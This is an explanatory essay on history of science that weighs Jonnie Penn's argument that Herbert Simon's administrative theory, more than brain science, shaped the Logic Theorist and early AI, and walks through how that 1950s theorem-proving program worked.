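# Jonnie Penn on Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and "complex information processing"

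## Who is Jonnie Penn, and what does he say about Simon and Newell?

Jonnie Penn is a historian of information technology at the University of Cambridge. He argues that one founding strand of artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of the study of administration and out of operations research, the use of mathematics and statistics to improve military and, later, business operations. He says brain science contributed much less than you would expect from the field's talk of neurons and intelligence. His main example is the work of two Americans, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. In 1955 and 1956, they and a colleague, J. Clifford Shaw, built the Logic Theorist, a computer program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. They called this kind of work "complex information processing".

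Simon was a political scientist from the University of Chicago who taught at Carnegie Tech in Pittsburgh, now Carnegie Mellon University, and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Newell was a younger mathematician. The writer Pamela McCorduck, who knew him, recalls in *Allen Newell* that he said at the end of his life that he had devoted his career to understanding the human mind. Shaw had been an insurance actuary. The three collaborated at the RAND Corporation, a think-tank supported by the US Air Force, which had perhaps the largest computing facility in the world in the mid-1950s. The mathematician John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" for a summer research project at Dartmouth College in 1956.

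Penn is an Associate Teaching Professor at Cambridge and co-directs a master's course there in AI ethics and society, according to the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre where he is a faculty associate. He is open about his political commitments. He helped to develop WeClock, a tool for monitoring working patterns and wage theft, and in 2021 he published a call to "decomputerize".

Three of Penn's texts bear on Simon and Newell. The shortest is an essay, *AI thinks like a corporation—and that’s worrying*, which The Economist published on 26 November 2018, when Penn was a doctoral candidate. His Cambridge thesis, *Inventing Intelligence* (2020), covers the United States from about 1952 to 1961. The article *Animo nullius* (2023) condenses his argument about Simon and makes it part of a larger argument about today's technology companies. Its Latin title means "no persons' mind"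 and plays on *terra nullius*, the legal fiction that inhabited land belonged to nobody.

### Four claims about the Logic Theorist and its field

Penn does not number his claims, but his account contains four that a reader could accept or reject separately.

Penn argues that Simon's theory of administration supplied working concepts for the Logic Theorist. In his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, Simon had treated an organisation as a web of decisions. Its members take certain facts and values as given when they decide, and the organisation supplies many of these "decision premises". According to Penn, Simon, Newell and Shaw carried this idea over to the machine, along with means-ends analysis, in which one compares the present state with the goal and picks a step that reduces the difference. He thinks both devices reduced how much of the world's complexity the program had to handle. Penn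 also names formal logic as a source. He gives the borrowing from administration only a few sentences in the article and refers readers to pages 44 to 81 of the thesis for the demonstration.

Penn's most vivid evidence is a talk Simon and Newell gave in 1957, "Heuristic Problem Solving: The Next Advance in Operations Research". Simon told his listeners that physicists and electrical engineers had had little to do with inventing the digital computer, and that the real inventor was the economist Adam Smith. He explained that Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, used techniques from Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* to "manufacture" logarithms, and that Charles Babbage took the idea from Prony and designed machinery around it. Penn adds that Simon turned the same idea into software in the 1950s. The essay places the talk in London, while the article gives the audience as the Operations Research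 Society of America, which fits the talk's publication in the journal *Operations Research* in 1958.

The talk is good evidence of how Simon wanted operations researchers to see his work, but weaker evidence of what went into the Logic Theorist. Simon had every reason to claim a connection with that audience, and a retrospective account of the computer's origins does not establish where a particular technique in the program came from.

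Penn also calls the program "a model of human behaviour, not of biology", and specifically of problem solving as early twentieth-century logicians and post-war American administrators understood it. The contrast with biology is easy to accept. Simon and Newell presented their results as a model of human problem solving, and their colleagues went on studying people in the same spirit. Around 1960 Walter Reitman, of Carnegie Tech's Complex Information Processing group, and his co-investigator Marta Sánchez tape-recorded a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue at the piano. Reitman then searched the 150-page transcript for ideas for a new program, as the lecture *On fugues and functionalism* (2020) recounts. Nobody in that study looked at a brain, which fits Penn's contrast, but his link to administrators is harder to defend because nobody looked at an office either.

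In the essay, Penn writes that Simon, wanting a computer to think as a human does, "made it think like a corporation". He gives his reasoning in the article, where he reads *Administrative Behavior* as holding that one can explain everything an organisation does as a set of decisions, provided the organisation has a coherent and unchanging motive. Penn identifies that motive with maximising profit. But if any fixed goal will do, the theory fits an army or a city parks department as well as it fits a company, and "corporation" is too narrow a word. Penn himself quotes Simon's assumption that decision making in large organisations had not changed for "at least four thousand years". That assumption is about bureaucracy in general, and most of the bureaucracies it covers existed long before capitalism.

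Penn argues that the sponsors of early AI helped to make the field, though historians usually mention them only as background. He counts seven people from IBM among the twenty or so core participants at Dartmouth, three from Bell Laboratories, two from RAND and twelve from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then one of the country's largest non-industrial defence contractors. (The figures add up to more than twenty, so some people presumably appear twice.) With some reluctance, the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 of the $13,500 that the organisers wanted for the meeting, and the responsible officer, Robert Morison, called the grant a "modest gamble". Ray Solomonoff, who attended, later said that the Logic Theorist had solved "the demo to sponsor problem", meaning the need to show funders something that worked.

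Penn's most detailed example is McCarthy's career. McCarthy had never programmed a computer before 1955. He got his chance because IBM was funding a computation centre at MIT for twenty-five colleges and universities across New England, and Dartmouth chose him as its representative. He moved to the centre full-time in 1957 and a year later founded MIT's Artificial Intelligence Project with Marvin Minsky.

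Penn compares AI with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, to show that such support mattered. He follows the historian Andrew Pickering, who argued that cybernetics declined because it had no secure place in universities and so could not train students or grant degrees. The AI group at MIT, by contrast, reportedly had an annual budget in the millions less than a decade after Dartmouth, and groups at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon followed.

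This comparison is the article's closest thing to a test of the causal claim, and it offers some support. But Penn also reports that Morison and his Rockefeller colleague Warren Weaver had earlier funded the research that led to Norbert Wiener's book *Cybernetics*, so a wealthy patron alone cannot explain why one field lasted and the other did not. Lasting university posts and access to computers seem to be better explanations. Because so much of the detail concerns McCarthy and IBM, the case for Simon and Newell in particular has to rest on RAND, with its computers and its Systems Research Laboratory, one of the first experimental laboratories in management science.

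Penn also claims that the name "artificial intelligence" hid all this. Simon and Newell resisted the term at first, then began to use it interchangeably with their own. Penn thinks the new name and loose comparisons between computers and brains made work on search, storage, logistics and problem solving look like a science of the mind. He calls the choice to describe AI that way, and not as a science of operations and administration, "just that – a decision". In the thesis, he attributes much of this to Minsky's 1961 paper "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", which he thinks both consolidated and obscured the field's ties to industry and the military.

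### Simon beside three other founders

The thesis, *Inventing Intelligence*, goes beyond the essay's line about corporations. In it Penn compares four men whom historians often credit with laying the foundations of AI and machine learning, and looks for what each of them borrowed. Simon borrowed from management science and operations research. Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an early learning machine and a forerunner of today's neural networks. He explained the mind with the help of Friedrich Hayek's economics, in which order arises from a decentralised market, and relied on a style of statistics in which a function only has to fit the data. McCarthy built on automatic coding, the new software that spared programmers from writing out every machine instruction, and on his experience of teaching computing to other academics. Minsky started from cybernetics.

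The comparison lets Penn avoid the usual history of AI as a contest between researchers who programmed explicit reasoning with symbols and researchers who trained networks to learn. Simon and Rosenblatt were on opposite sides of that contest, but if Penn is right, both modelled the mind on a social arrangement, Simon on the administrative organisation and Rosenblatt on the market.

McCarthy and Minsky fit the pattern less well. Automatic coding was an engineering technique, even though IBM had commercial reasons to promote it. Cybernetics came partly from mathematical biology, so physiology is also among AI's sources, through Minsky. The four cases therefore support the view that AI had several sources and that administration was an important one. They do not fully support the opening sentence of the 2023 article, where Penn traces elements of the field's theoretical origins to "capitalism,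 not neurophysiology".

### The quarrel with earlier histories

Surprisingly few accounts of AI mention administration, given how much it mattered to Simon. Penn attributes this to how the standard histories were written. He singles out McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History* (1993) as "quasi-official." Both are histories of ideas based mainly on long interviews with leading researchers. McCorduck opens hers by presenting modern AI as the latest and most successful instance of a long Western tradition of artificial minds. Penn objects that this kind of story leaves no room for operations research or military funding. He thinks McCorduck probably introduced the phrase "founding fathers" into the history of AI, and he points out that neither IBM nor RAND has ever been counted among them.

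In the article, Penn extends the criticism to Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who wrote a two-volume history of her field, *Mind as Machine* (2006). He relies on a review by the historian Jamie Cohen-Cole, who faulted Boden for treating institutions and circumstances as extraneous to the story.

This seems a fair complaint about the books' emphasis, but it goes a little too far as a description of their contents, since Penn's own source for the million-dollar budgets of the early AI groups is Crevier. Penn was also not the first to connect Simon's computing with bureaucracy. The historian Hunter Heyck had published a biography of Simon in 2005 and a two-part article on "Herbert Simon and the bureaucratic mind" in 2008. *Histories of artificial intelligence*, which Penn co-wrote with Ali, Dick and others, cites both.

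That text introduces a special issue of the journal BJHS Themes, published in December 2023. Penn was one of the issue's six guest editors, and *Animo nullius* is among its articles. The issue came out of "Histories of AI: A Genealogy of Power", a seminar that Penn helped to organise and that ran at Cambridge from May 2020 to December 2021, according to the university's *Histories of AI* page. Ali and colleagues propose that the "Information Age", which began in the 1950s, is an extension of a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s. They report that their contributors, who wrote on places as far apart as the Soviet Union, India and Argentina, stressed managerial techniques more often than the editors had expected. Penn is therefore not alone in stressing these techniques, although papers for an issue with "power" in its subtitle were likely to do so.

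The editors also say that they offer "less a search for origins" than a tracing of many connected lines. Penn makes more definite claims about what three men took from one book and put into one program, the Logic Theorist. Simon and Newell left enough writing for others to check those claims.

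## What was Simon's theory of administration, and how did it lead him to computers?

Simon's theory of administration began with a class paper he wrote as an undergraduate at Chicago, about how the government of Milwaukee, his home town, divided scarce money between competing aims in running its playgrounds. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, describes the paper as an epiphany, because Simon realised that people's choice of values determines what the facts mean to them. Suppose one official wants to spend the money on mending swings and another wants to hire people to lead games. They may agree about what everything costs and how many children come, but more facts will not settle their disagreement, because one thinks of a playground as city property to look after and the other thinks of it as a place for bringing up children.

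Clarence Ridley, who taught at Chicago, noticed the paper, and he and Simon went on to write a handbook on measuring the work of city governments. From 1938 to 1942 Simon worked on public administration at the University of California in Berkeley. INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, dates his dissertation defence to 1942 and his doctorate to 1943. He published a revised version of the dissertation as *Administrative Behavior* in 1947. The dissertation is about five years older than the book, though Penn's wording in *AI thinks like a corporation*, that Simon's "doctoral dissertation in 1947 became" the book, could suggest that both date from the same year. Simon later noted that the book appeared shortly after the first modern electronic computer. The dissertation came before that computer, so Simon cannot have got his starting point from computers.

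### Decisions and their premises

The fourth edition of *Administrative Behavior* (1997) keeps the 1947 text and adds a commentary to each chapter, so readers can tell Simon's early ideas from his later ones. Simon originally complained that writers on administration treated it as the art of "getting things done" and paid little attention to how people choose what to do. He thought people made choices at every level of an organisation. In a battle, the machine gunner does the fighting, but the major is likely to have more influence on the outcome because he decides where the gunner stands and what his objective is. On this view, an organisation works by influencing the decisions of the people at the bottom, and understanding it requires tracing those decisions. Simon defined a decision broadly, as any process that narrows the many things a person could do to the one thing he does, so even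 a typist's trained reflex counts.

Every decision rests on premises of fact and of value. When a city opens a new street, engineers can say how long each type of pavement lasts and what it costs, but nobody can find out in the same way how much safety is worth compared with speed, or which taxpayers ought to pay. Simon had learned to draw this line sharply from logical positivism, a school of philosophy which held that statements about values have no scientific meaning. Rudolf Carnap, one of its leading members, taught at Chicago.

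The premises form chains of means and ends. A man contracts his leg muscles to take a step, takes the step to reach a mail box, goes to the mail box to post a letter, and posts the letter to tell somebody something. Each end is a means to a further end, until he arrives at something he wants for its own sake. Simon called the choice of final goals a value judgment and the choice of ways to reach them a factual judgment. He called behaviour rational if it served goals the person had already chosen, whatever they were.

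In an organisation, many people share one chain of means and ends. The city gives the fire chief his goal, and he works out how to achieve it without asking whether parks matter more than fire engines. Simon thought rational administration would be impossible without this narrowing, because nobody could weigh every decision against all human values.

Organisations narrow their members' decisions in several ways. In Simon's definition, a subordinate accepts authority whenever he acts on a superior's decision without examining its merits, and he will do so only within a certain "zone of acceptance". Training gives people facts, approved solutions and sometimes values, so that they need fewer orders. Fixed procedures and plans settle other questions in advance. Ten people building a boat together will probably do better with one mediocre design that they all follow than with ten designs of their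 own. Loyalty to the group makes members judge their options by what is good for the group. But as Simon knew well from city government, it also leaves department heads unable to weigh their own budgets fairly against anyone else's, so somebody outside the departments has to do it.

Spender points out that Simon later came to treat the premise, rather than the whole decision, as the basic unit of analysis. In the 1997 commentary, Simon compared decision-making to manufacturing. Engineers, lawyers and marketing specialists each supply premises, and the organisation assembles them into a decision to launch a product. This view presumably appeals to Penn because, if a decision has separable parts that come from outside the person who makes it, a machine might be able to put them together.

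### Stopping at "good enough"

Two of Simon's best-known terms, "bounded rationality" and "satisficing", do not appear in his 1947 book, *Administrative Behavior*. Bounded rationality means rational choice within the limits of a person's knowledge, time and ability to calculate. Daston, in *Simon and the Sirens* (2015), finds the idea in the book but dates the term to Simon's *Models of Man* (1957). Satisficing means searching only until an option is good enough. Simon used the verb "satisfice" in print in 1956. He had set out the idea a year earlier in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, where he used neither term but referred to "limited" and "approximate" rationality.

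His example in the article is a man who is selling his house and regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon gives an outcome the value *V* = 1 if the price is acceptable and *V* = 0 if it is not. If offers of $13,500, $14,200 and $15,500 arrive on successive days, the seller refuses the first two, accepts the third and stops, even though a buyer willing to pay $17,000 might have turned up the next day.

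An economist would object that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that the seller often has to accept or reject one offer before he sees the next. He called the threshold for a satisfactory offer the "aspiration level", a term from psychology, and suggested that it rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they do not. A seller who gets only low offers will lower his price, so he will usually sell in the end.

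Getting the best possible result requires much more information. In an appendix, Simon derived that a seller who wants to maximise his expected price should refuse, each day, any offer below what he can expect to get by waiting. Suppose he must sell a house within three days, and each day's offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On day three he has to take whatever he is offered, which averages $15,000, so on day two he should refuse $12,000. The three possible offers on day two therefore give him an expected price of $15,000, $15,000 or $18,000, which averages $16,000. So on day one he should accept only $18,000.

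The arithmetic is easy only because the example gives the probability of every offer on every day. Real sellers seldom know these probabilities. Simon thought they start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations".

Simon tried the same approach on chess. He roughly estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. When he looked for a good move instead of the best one in two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each.

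The article also changed his theory of administration. Simon wrote that "economic man", the all-knowing chooser of economics textbooks, needed drastic revision, and that "administrative man" did too. He argued that organisations have the structures they do because their members have limited minds. If people could calculate everything, most of the problems of how to structure a firm or an agency would disappear. Heukelom (2006), in *What Simon Says*, takes the central theme of Simon's research to be that people organise to reach a higher degree of rationality than any of them could alone.

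### Does the theory assume a profit motive?

The motive that Penn reads into Simon's scheme, "the capitalist prerogative to maximize profit", is hard to find in the book. Simon wrote in the preface to the first edition, dated December 1946, that he wanted to build tools for his own research "in the field of public administration". Most of the extended examples in the opening chapter come from government, including a police department, a street project and a recreation department.

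The recreation department is a problem for the idea of a coherent motive. It aims to improve children's health, give them something good to do with their free time and prevent juvenile delinquency, and it has similar aims for adults. Simon allows that its administrator may never weigh these goals against each other, but his decisions will still favour some of them. If he spends most of his budget on athletics for teenage boys, he has given that goal a large weight, whether or not he meant to. Simon thought an observer could work out from an organisation's decisions how much each goal counted in practice, so he did not require the organisation to start with one clear goal.

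The chapter discusses profit as one reason people take part in organisations. Simon takes a business as his model "for the moment" and says he is simplifying. In a shoe factory, the entrepreneur wants profit, the employees want wages and the customers want shoes, but the organisation's objective is to make shoes. Profit is the owner's personal reason for pursuing that objective, as wages are the workers'. Simon also considers the commandment to be efficient a major influence on any administrator, but says it is "completely neutral as to what goals are to be attained".

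The word "maximize" is as doubtful as "profit", because Simon spent much of his career attacking the assumption that people or firms maximise anything. The 1955 article is one of his main attacks on it. In the 1997 commentary, he called the firm of economic theory, with its profit-maximising entrepreneur, "a pitifully skeletonized abstraction". He complained in his Nobel lecture that leading economists, including Milton Friedman, had refused to count research on how people really make decisions as economics.

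Penn has a better case if "economic" means thrifty. Daston argues that bounded rationality "bears the birthmark of its origins in economics" because it concerns the most efficient means to a given end, cuts those means down as far as possible, and leaves little room for deliberation. By cutting down the means, she argues, it imposes limits on thinking as well as admitting them. She also connects Simon's habit of dividing problems into small manageable processes with the division of labour in factories. Simon made a similar connection in his 1957 lecture to operations researchers. Still, thrift is not the same as profit, and a city with too little money for its playgrounds has to be thrifty too. Simon found his problem in city government and only later turned it against economics, so even "origins in economics" seems a little strong.

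A fairer objection would be that Simon looks at organisations from the manager's side. In his account, members take their goals from above, and much of the book is about how to get them to decide in line with the organisation's goals. He described the book as "generally upbeat about organizations", and *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) finds it surprisingly positive about how rationally organisations reach decisions. Penn's other phrase, "post-war American administrative logic", fits the book much better than his phrase about profit.

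The phrase "at least four thousand years", which Penn quotes, comes from Simon's introduction to the 1997 edition, written four decades after the Logic Theorist. In it, he says that large organisations have existed for that long and that the way the armies of Nineveh and Egypt made decisions looks familiar today. He may well have thought so in 1955, but the quotation is not evidence that he did.

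### From air-defence crews to symbols

By the early 1950s Simon was a consultant at RAND, and the first version of his article on rational choice was a RAND paper. In its summary, Simon (1953) wrote about choice by organisms "of limited computational ability", which already sounds like a description of a machine with too little memory.

Newell was approaching the same subject from another direction. He had joined a RAND group that studied the Air Force's logistics, and he co-wrote two reports on a formal theory of organisations. Then he spent six weeks at the Munitions Board in Washington and saw how far such models were from reality. Experiments with small groups did not satisfy him either. In 1952, with Air Force money, he and three colleagues set up a full-scale simulation of an early-warning station, which was the start of the Systems Research Laboratory. They recorded all the crews'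 interactions with their radar screens, with the interceptor aircraft and with each other to find out how groups handle information and make decisions.

Simon met Newell when he came to advise the laboratory. In *Allen Newell*, his memoir of his friend, Simon recalls that within minutes they found that they both wanted to understand decisions in organisations by studying how people process information. This is good support for Penn, since the study of administration brought together two of the three men who built the Logic Theorist.

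The laboratory turned to a computer because its crews needed radar screens with moving blips, and it had no equipment that could produce them. Newell and Shaw, then a programmer at RAND, used a Card-Programmed Calculator, a forerunner of the modern computer, to work out each aircraft's position from moment to moment and print maps with marks that stood for the aircraft. Simon writes that this showed all three of them that a computer could do more than arithmetic, because it could arrange symbols that were not numbers.

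Penn relies on the historian Jon Agar's broader comparison between bureaucracies and digital computers. In *The Government Machine* (2003), Agar followed the British civil service as it grew from 16,000 employees in 1797 to 460,000 in 1999. In Penn's summary, bureaucracies and computers both process large quantities of information through a hierarchy of rules that are set in advance but adaptable. A clerk who checks a form against a rule book and sends it to the right desk is doing roughly what a program does with a piece of data. Agar also noted that the British government had subsidised Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator of the 1820s, and he called Babbage's designs "materialisations of state activity". Others still use the comparison. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* credits Simon with the view that markets and bureaucracies process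 complex information, as computers do.

Agar admitted he could not tell whether the likeness was trivial or profound. By itself it proves little, because any two systems that handle information by rules will look somewhat alike, whatever their history. It also concerns the state, so it does not support Penn's claim about corporations. The RAND laboratory is better evidence of a real connection, since the same few people observed crews and programmed a machine as part of one project.

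Computers may also have influenced Simon's theory. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that scientists often turn their tools into theories, and that Simon and Newell came to see the mind as a computer after working with computers. Simon disagreed. The dates partly support both views. Simon thought that people reason within limits before he had a computer, but the idea that thinking consists of manipulating symbols seems to have come to him only after he had seen a machine manipulate them.

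In the summer of 1954, during a drive to some Air Force exercises, Simon and Newell talked at length about simulating human problem solving on a computer, but they went on with their research on organisations. That September, at a RAND seminar, Newell heard Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratories describe a working program that learned to recognise letters, and he decided on the spot to study human thinking by simulating it. Within months he had designed a chess program that would stop searching when it found a move good enough to meet its aspiration level, which was much the same rule as the house seller's. He also drew on other sources, including proposals for chess programs by Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. He never finished the program.

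Simon had been teaching since 1949 at Carnegie Tech's new business school, the Graduate School of Industrial Administration. Before he heard Selfridge, Newell had already arranged to join Simon there to research organisations. He moved to Pittsburgh early in 1955, and RAND kept him on its payroll as a one-man outpost. He came to earn a doctorate in industrial management, and he started work on a machine that would play chess.

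## How did the Logic Theorist work, and how much of it came from administration?

Newell, Simon and Shaw soon put the chess machine aside for something simpler. They tried geometry, then settled on symbolic logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, as Laird and Rosenbloom report in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). In that work, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. The second chapter contains about sixty theorems about words such as "not", "or" and "implies", all of which follow from five axioms. The Logic Theorist's task was to find proofs of these theorems.

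Simon simulated the program by hand on 15 December 1955. Laird and Rosenbloom date its first machine proof to 9 August 1956. In *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) puts the first machine proofs a few months later. The machine was the JOHNNIAC, RAND's own computer, which performed about 15,000 operations per second and had 4,096 words of fast memory.

### Proving theorem 2.01

The first theorem the machine proved was number 2.01, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". This means that a statement that implies its own negation is false, as Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem pm2.01* explains. For example, if assuming that there is a largest whole number leads to the conclusion that there isn't one, then there isn't one.

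The program stored each expression as a list of symbols, linked so that it could find the main connective and the parts on either side. It worked backward from the theorem, looking for something already known that would yield it.

The program first computed a rough description of each expression so that it didn't have to try everything on its list. It counted the levels of nesting, the different variables and the places where variables occur. The left side of theorem 2.01 has one variable in two places, and the right side has one variable in one place. Only one of the five axioms, "(A or A) implies A", fits that description. The others have two or three variables.

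The program then tried to make the theorem and the axiom identical, piece by piece. Both have "implies" as their main connective. On the left, the theorem has another "implies" where the axiom has "or", but *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so the program could rewrite "p implies not-p" as "not-p or not-p". After that, the two expressions differ only in that one has "not-p" wherever the other has "A". Written forward, the proof is:

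1. (A or A) implies A. This is the axiom.
2. (not-p or not-p) implies not-p. Substitute "not-p" for "A" throughout.
3. (p implies not-p) implies not-p. Replace "not-p or not-p" using the definition of "implies".

### What the program did when substitution failed

Few theorems are this close to an axiom. If substitution failed, the program tried detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. After that it tried chaining. To prove "A implies C", it looked for a known theorem "A implies B" and then tried to prove "B implies C", or it looked for "B implies C" and then tried to prove "A implies B". Each step produced a new problem of the same kind, so the program could use all its methods again.

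*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) illustrates this with the theorem "p implies p". Substitution fails because the program finds no similar theorem. Detachment finds "p implies (p implies p)", which would prove the theorem if the program could prove p. It can't, because p stands for any statement, true or false. Chaining then finds a theorem the program already has, "p implies (p or p)". The program now needs only "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom.

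The rules of logic allow all these steps but do not specify which to take, just as the rules of chess do not specify which legal move is good. The Logic Theorist chose steps using heuristics, rules that shorten a search without guaranteeing a solution. The rough descriptions let it limit substitution to about a tenth of the theorems on its list. Newell and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search through possible proofs, the main alternative they considered, would take hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes.

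But exhaustive search was a weak method to compare the program with. Logicians already had a mechanical test for this kind of logic, the truth table, which establishes that theorem 2.01 is always true by checking two cases, p true and p false. The program was meant to find proofs from the axioms, which a truth table does not provide. Still, the test shows that work on this kind of logic did not require imitating human problem solving. Simon and his colleagues chose to imitate it because they wanted to understand people.

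### Thirty-eight theorems out of fifty-two

In the main experiment, the team gave the program the axioms and then the first 52 theorems of the chapter, in the book's order. It proved 38 of them, or 73%. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. Simon showed Russell a proof of theorem 2.85 that was shorter than the published one, and Russell was delighted, according to Shrager.

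Newell and colleagues do not discuss the 14 failures individually, but their timings suggest a reason. The time needed to find a proof rose steeply, perhaps exponentially, with each extra step, and the program stopped trying after a while. A theorem that was several steps from anything on the list could easily take too long to prove.

The program's performance therefore depended heavily on which theorems were on the list. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved theorem 2.12 in about 10 seconds and a single step. With only the axioms, it failed, but when the team added theorem 2.03, it succeeded in 15 minutes and three steps. Extra theorems could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took about 15 minutes with only the axioms and theorem 2.16, but about 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems, because the program explored many dead ends.

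It is not quite clear what the list contained in the main experiment. Newell and colleagues first write that the program stored each theorem once it had proved it, but later in the same paper refer to "all the prior theorems". If the team also supplied the theorems the program had failed to prove, the 38 successes are a little less impressive, since some may have depended on results it could not have reached by itself.

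Shrager recently wrote a new interpreter for IPL-V, a later version of the programming language that the team had invented for the Logic Theorist, and used it to run the code in Stefferud's *The Logic Theory Machine* (1963). The program proved 16 of 23 theorems, seven of which come from later chapters of *Principia*. But Stefferud's code was a teaching version, which simplified parts of the original program and added a new method for replacing part of an expression. The re-run is therefore good evidence that the design works, but weaker evidence about the original score.

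### Premises, "good enough" and limited attention

The decision premise is Penn's main candidate for an idea that the Logic Theorist borrowed from administration. The program took as given the axioms, the theorems on its list and the methods its programmers supplied. If the list included theorems it had failed to prove, it relied on them without examining their merits, as a subordinate in Simon's theory does with an order. But a schoolchild who uses Pythagoras' theorem without being able to prove it does the same, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing.

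Newell and colleagues do not draw the parallel with organisations in their 1958 paper. They say their theory is closest to the work of the psychologists Otto Selz and Adriaan de Groot. De Groot had studied how chess players think. Following Selz, he described thinking as a series of operations in which the outcome of each step determines the next, and he found the same hierarchy of problems and subproblems that the program generates. Newell and colleagues were willing to mention economics, and they note in a footnote that the psychologist Jerome Bruner had taken his term "strategy" from economics and game theory.

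The paper doesn't mention administration, which is weak evidence against Penn's view. It appeared in *Psychological Review*, where the three men had as much reason to cite psychologists as Simon had to cite Adam Smith when addressing operations researchers.

Satisficing also describes the Logic Theorist only loosely. The program stopped at the first proof it found and did not look for a shorter or more elegant one, and in that sense it was like the man who sells his house to the first acceptable buyer. But a proof is either valid or not, so the program had no equivalent of an asking price to set, and most people who look for a proof stop when they have one. The program also had no aspiration level to lower. When it had searched long enough without success, it stopped. Newell's unfinished chess design is a much better example because it did have an aspiration level. That design came before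 the Logic Theorist, so the team certainly had the idea, but logic gave them little opportunity to use it.

Penn's argument is stronger on limited attention. The Logic Theorist's heuristics narrowed what it had to consider, as orders, training and procedures do for members of the organisations Simon described. While it was looking for theorems to use in a substitution, it ignored any that might later be useful for detachment. Simon had already relied on such narrowing in his 1955 chess example, so this is a real continuity in his thinking.

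It is harder to show that a particular technique came from the theory of organisations. Newell and colleagues discuss the program's one-track attention under the psychological term "set", meaning a readiness to respond in a certain way. They call such effects "natural and unintended by-products" of a program designed to be efficient. If that is right, they did not borrow this feature from the theory of organisations or anywhere else.

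### Means-ends analysis came later

Penn also lists means-ends analysis among the ideas in the Logic Theorist that came from administration. Whether he is right depends on what the term means. The Logic Theorist had something like the chains of means and ends in *Administrative Behavior*, because when it could not prove a theorem, it tried to prove another that would lead to the first.

In the stricter sense, means-ends analysis means choosing each step because it removes some difference between the present state and the goal. In *Allen Newell*, Simon writes that he and Newell extracted this technique in the summer of 1957 from the record of one person thinking aloud while solving logic problems. The Logic Theorist had been running for months by then. Shrager credits the program with means-ends analysis and says the team derived it from studying such records, but Simon's dates contradict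 this. The team began its thinking-aloud experiments around the beginning of 1957, and Newell and colleagues wrote that they had not devised the Logic Theorist "by fitting it directly to human data".

Laird and Rosenbloom give the same order of events. When the team compared the Logic Theorist with people working on logic problems, they saw that the people were more goal-directed, and they designed a new program, the General Problem Solver. Its first flowchart dates from October 1957.

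Laird and Rosenbloom explain the new program, the General Problem Solver, with a journey from Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The largest difference between the present situation and the goal is the distance, more than 2,000 miles, and a flight would reduce it most. But the traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket. The program would treat each obstacle as a new problem and apply the same procedure until it reached something the traveller could do at once, such as walking to the door.

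The Logic Theorist had a small version of this. When it compared theorem 2.01 with the axiom, it found that one had "implies" where the other had "or" and applied a definition to remove the difference. But it did this only while matching two expressions. It tried substitution, detachment and chaining in a fixed order rather than choosing between them by which would bring it closer to the goal.

Simon mentions in passing that he and Newell made this discovery while at a workshop on organisational behaviour at Carnegie Tech, but the evidence they were looking at came from one person doing logic. Penn's claim therefore holds for the general idea of pursuing goals through subgoals, but not for the technique that made the term famous in AI.

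### Other sources for the program

The team took their problems, notation and legal steps from logic, but not their method of search. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the separation of logic from the psychology of thinking to between 1910 and 1945. By the time he and Simon began working with *Principia*, few people would have read it as a description of how anyone thinks.

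The mathematician George Pólya is a more likely source for the search. His *How to Solve It* (1945) taught students heuristics for finding proofs, including working backward from what they want to show. Newell took every course Pólya taught at Stanford, Simon had read the book, and Simon thought their shared interest in heuristics helped them get on so quickly when they met. Yet Laird and Rosenbloom point out that the early papers on the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver never refer to Pólya. Hardly anyone would rule him out as a source on that basis, so the missing references to administration are not strong evidence against its influence either.

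Oliver Selfridge's program for recognising letters seems to have contributed more confidence than technique. Laird and Rosenbloom date Selfridge's talk to mid-November 1954, but Simon dates it to September.

The chess design contributed more. It already included subgoals and rules of thumb for cutting down a search, and Newell had planned to describe the board in a language that resembled formal logic. When he presented it in March 1955, the commentator Walter Pitts remarked that the other speakers were imitating the nervous system, while Newell preferred "to imitate the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind". Final causes are purposes. Like Penn, Pitts contrasted Newell's approach with imitating biology, but he described it as imitating the mind and did not mention office administration.

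People's reports of their own thinking influenced the Logic Theorist less than its publicity might suggest. In the abstract of *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), Newell and Simon compared the program's heuristics to "those that have been observed in human problem-solving activity". They had not yet begun their own thinking-aloud experiments, so they must have relied on other people's observations or on everyday experience.

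Penn could find some support in the origin of those experiments. Laird and Rosenbloom see the tape recordings of RAND's air-defence crews as a precursor of Newell's later work on people thinking aloud. If they are right, the study of organisations gave AI a research method, which is a different influence from the one Penn describes.

Simon did acknowledge a general debt to administration. In *Allen Newell*, he writes that Newell already knew about computers, heuristics, information processing in organisations, cybernetics and proposals for chess programs when he heard Selfridge speak. Organisations are one of these five items, and administration seems to have contributed about that share of the Logic Theorist.

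### Did the computer shape the theory?

If Gigerenzer and Goldstein are right, Simon and Newell took their picture of the mind mainly from the computer rather than from offices or brains.

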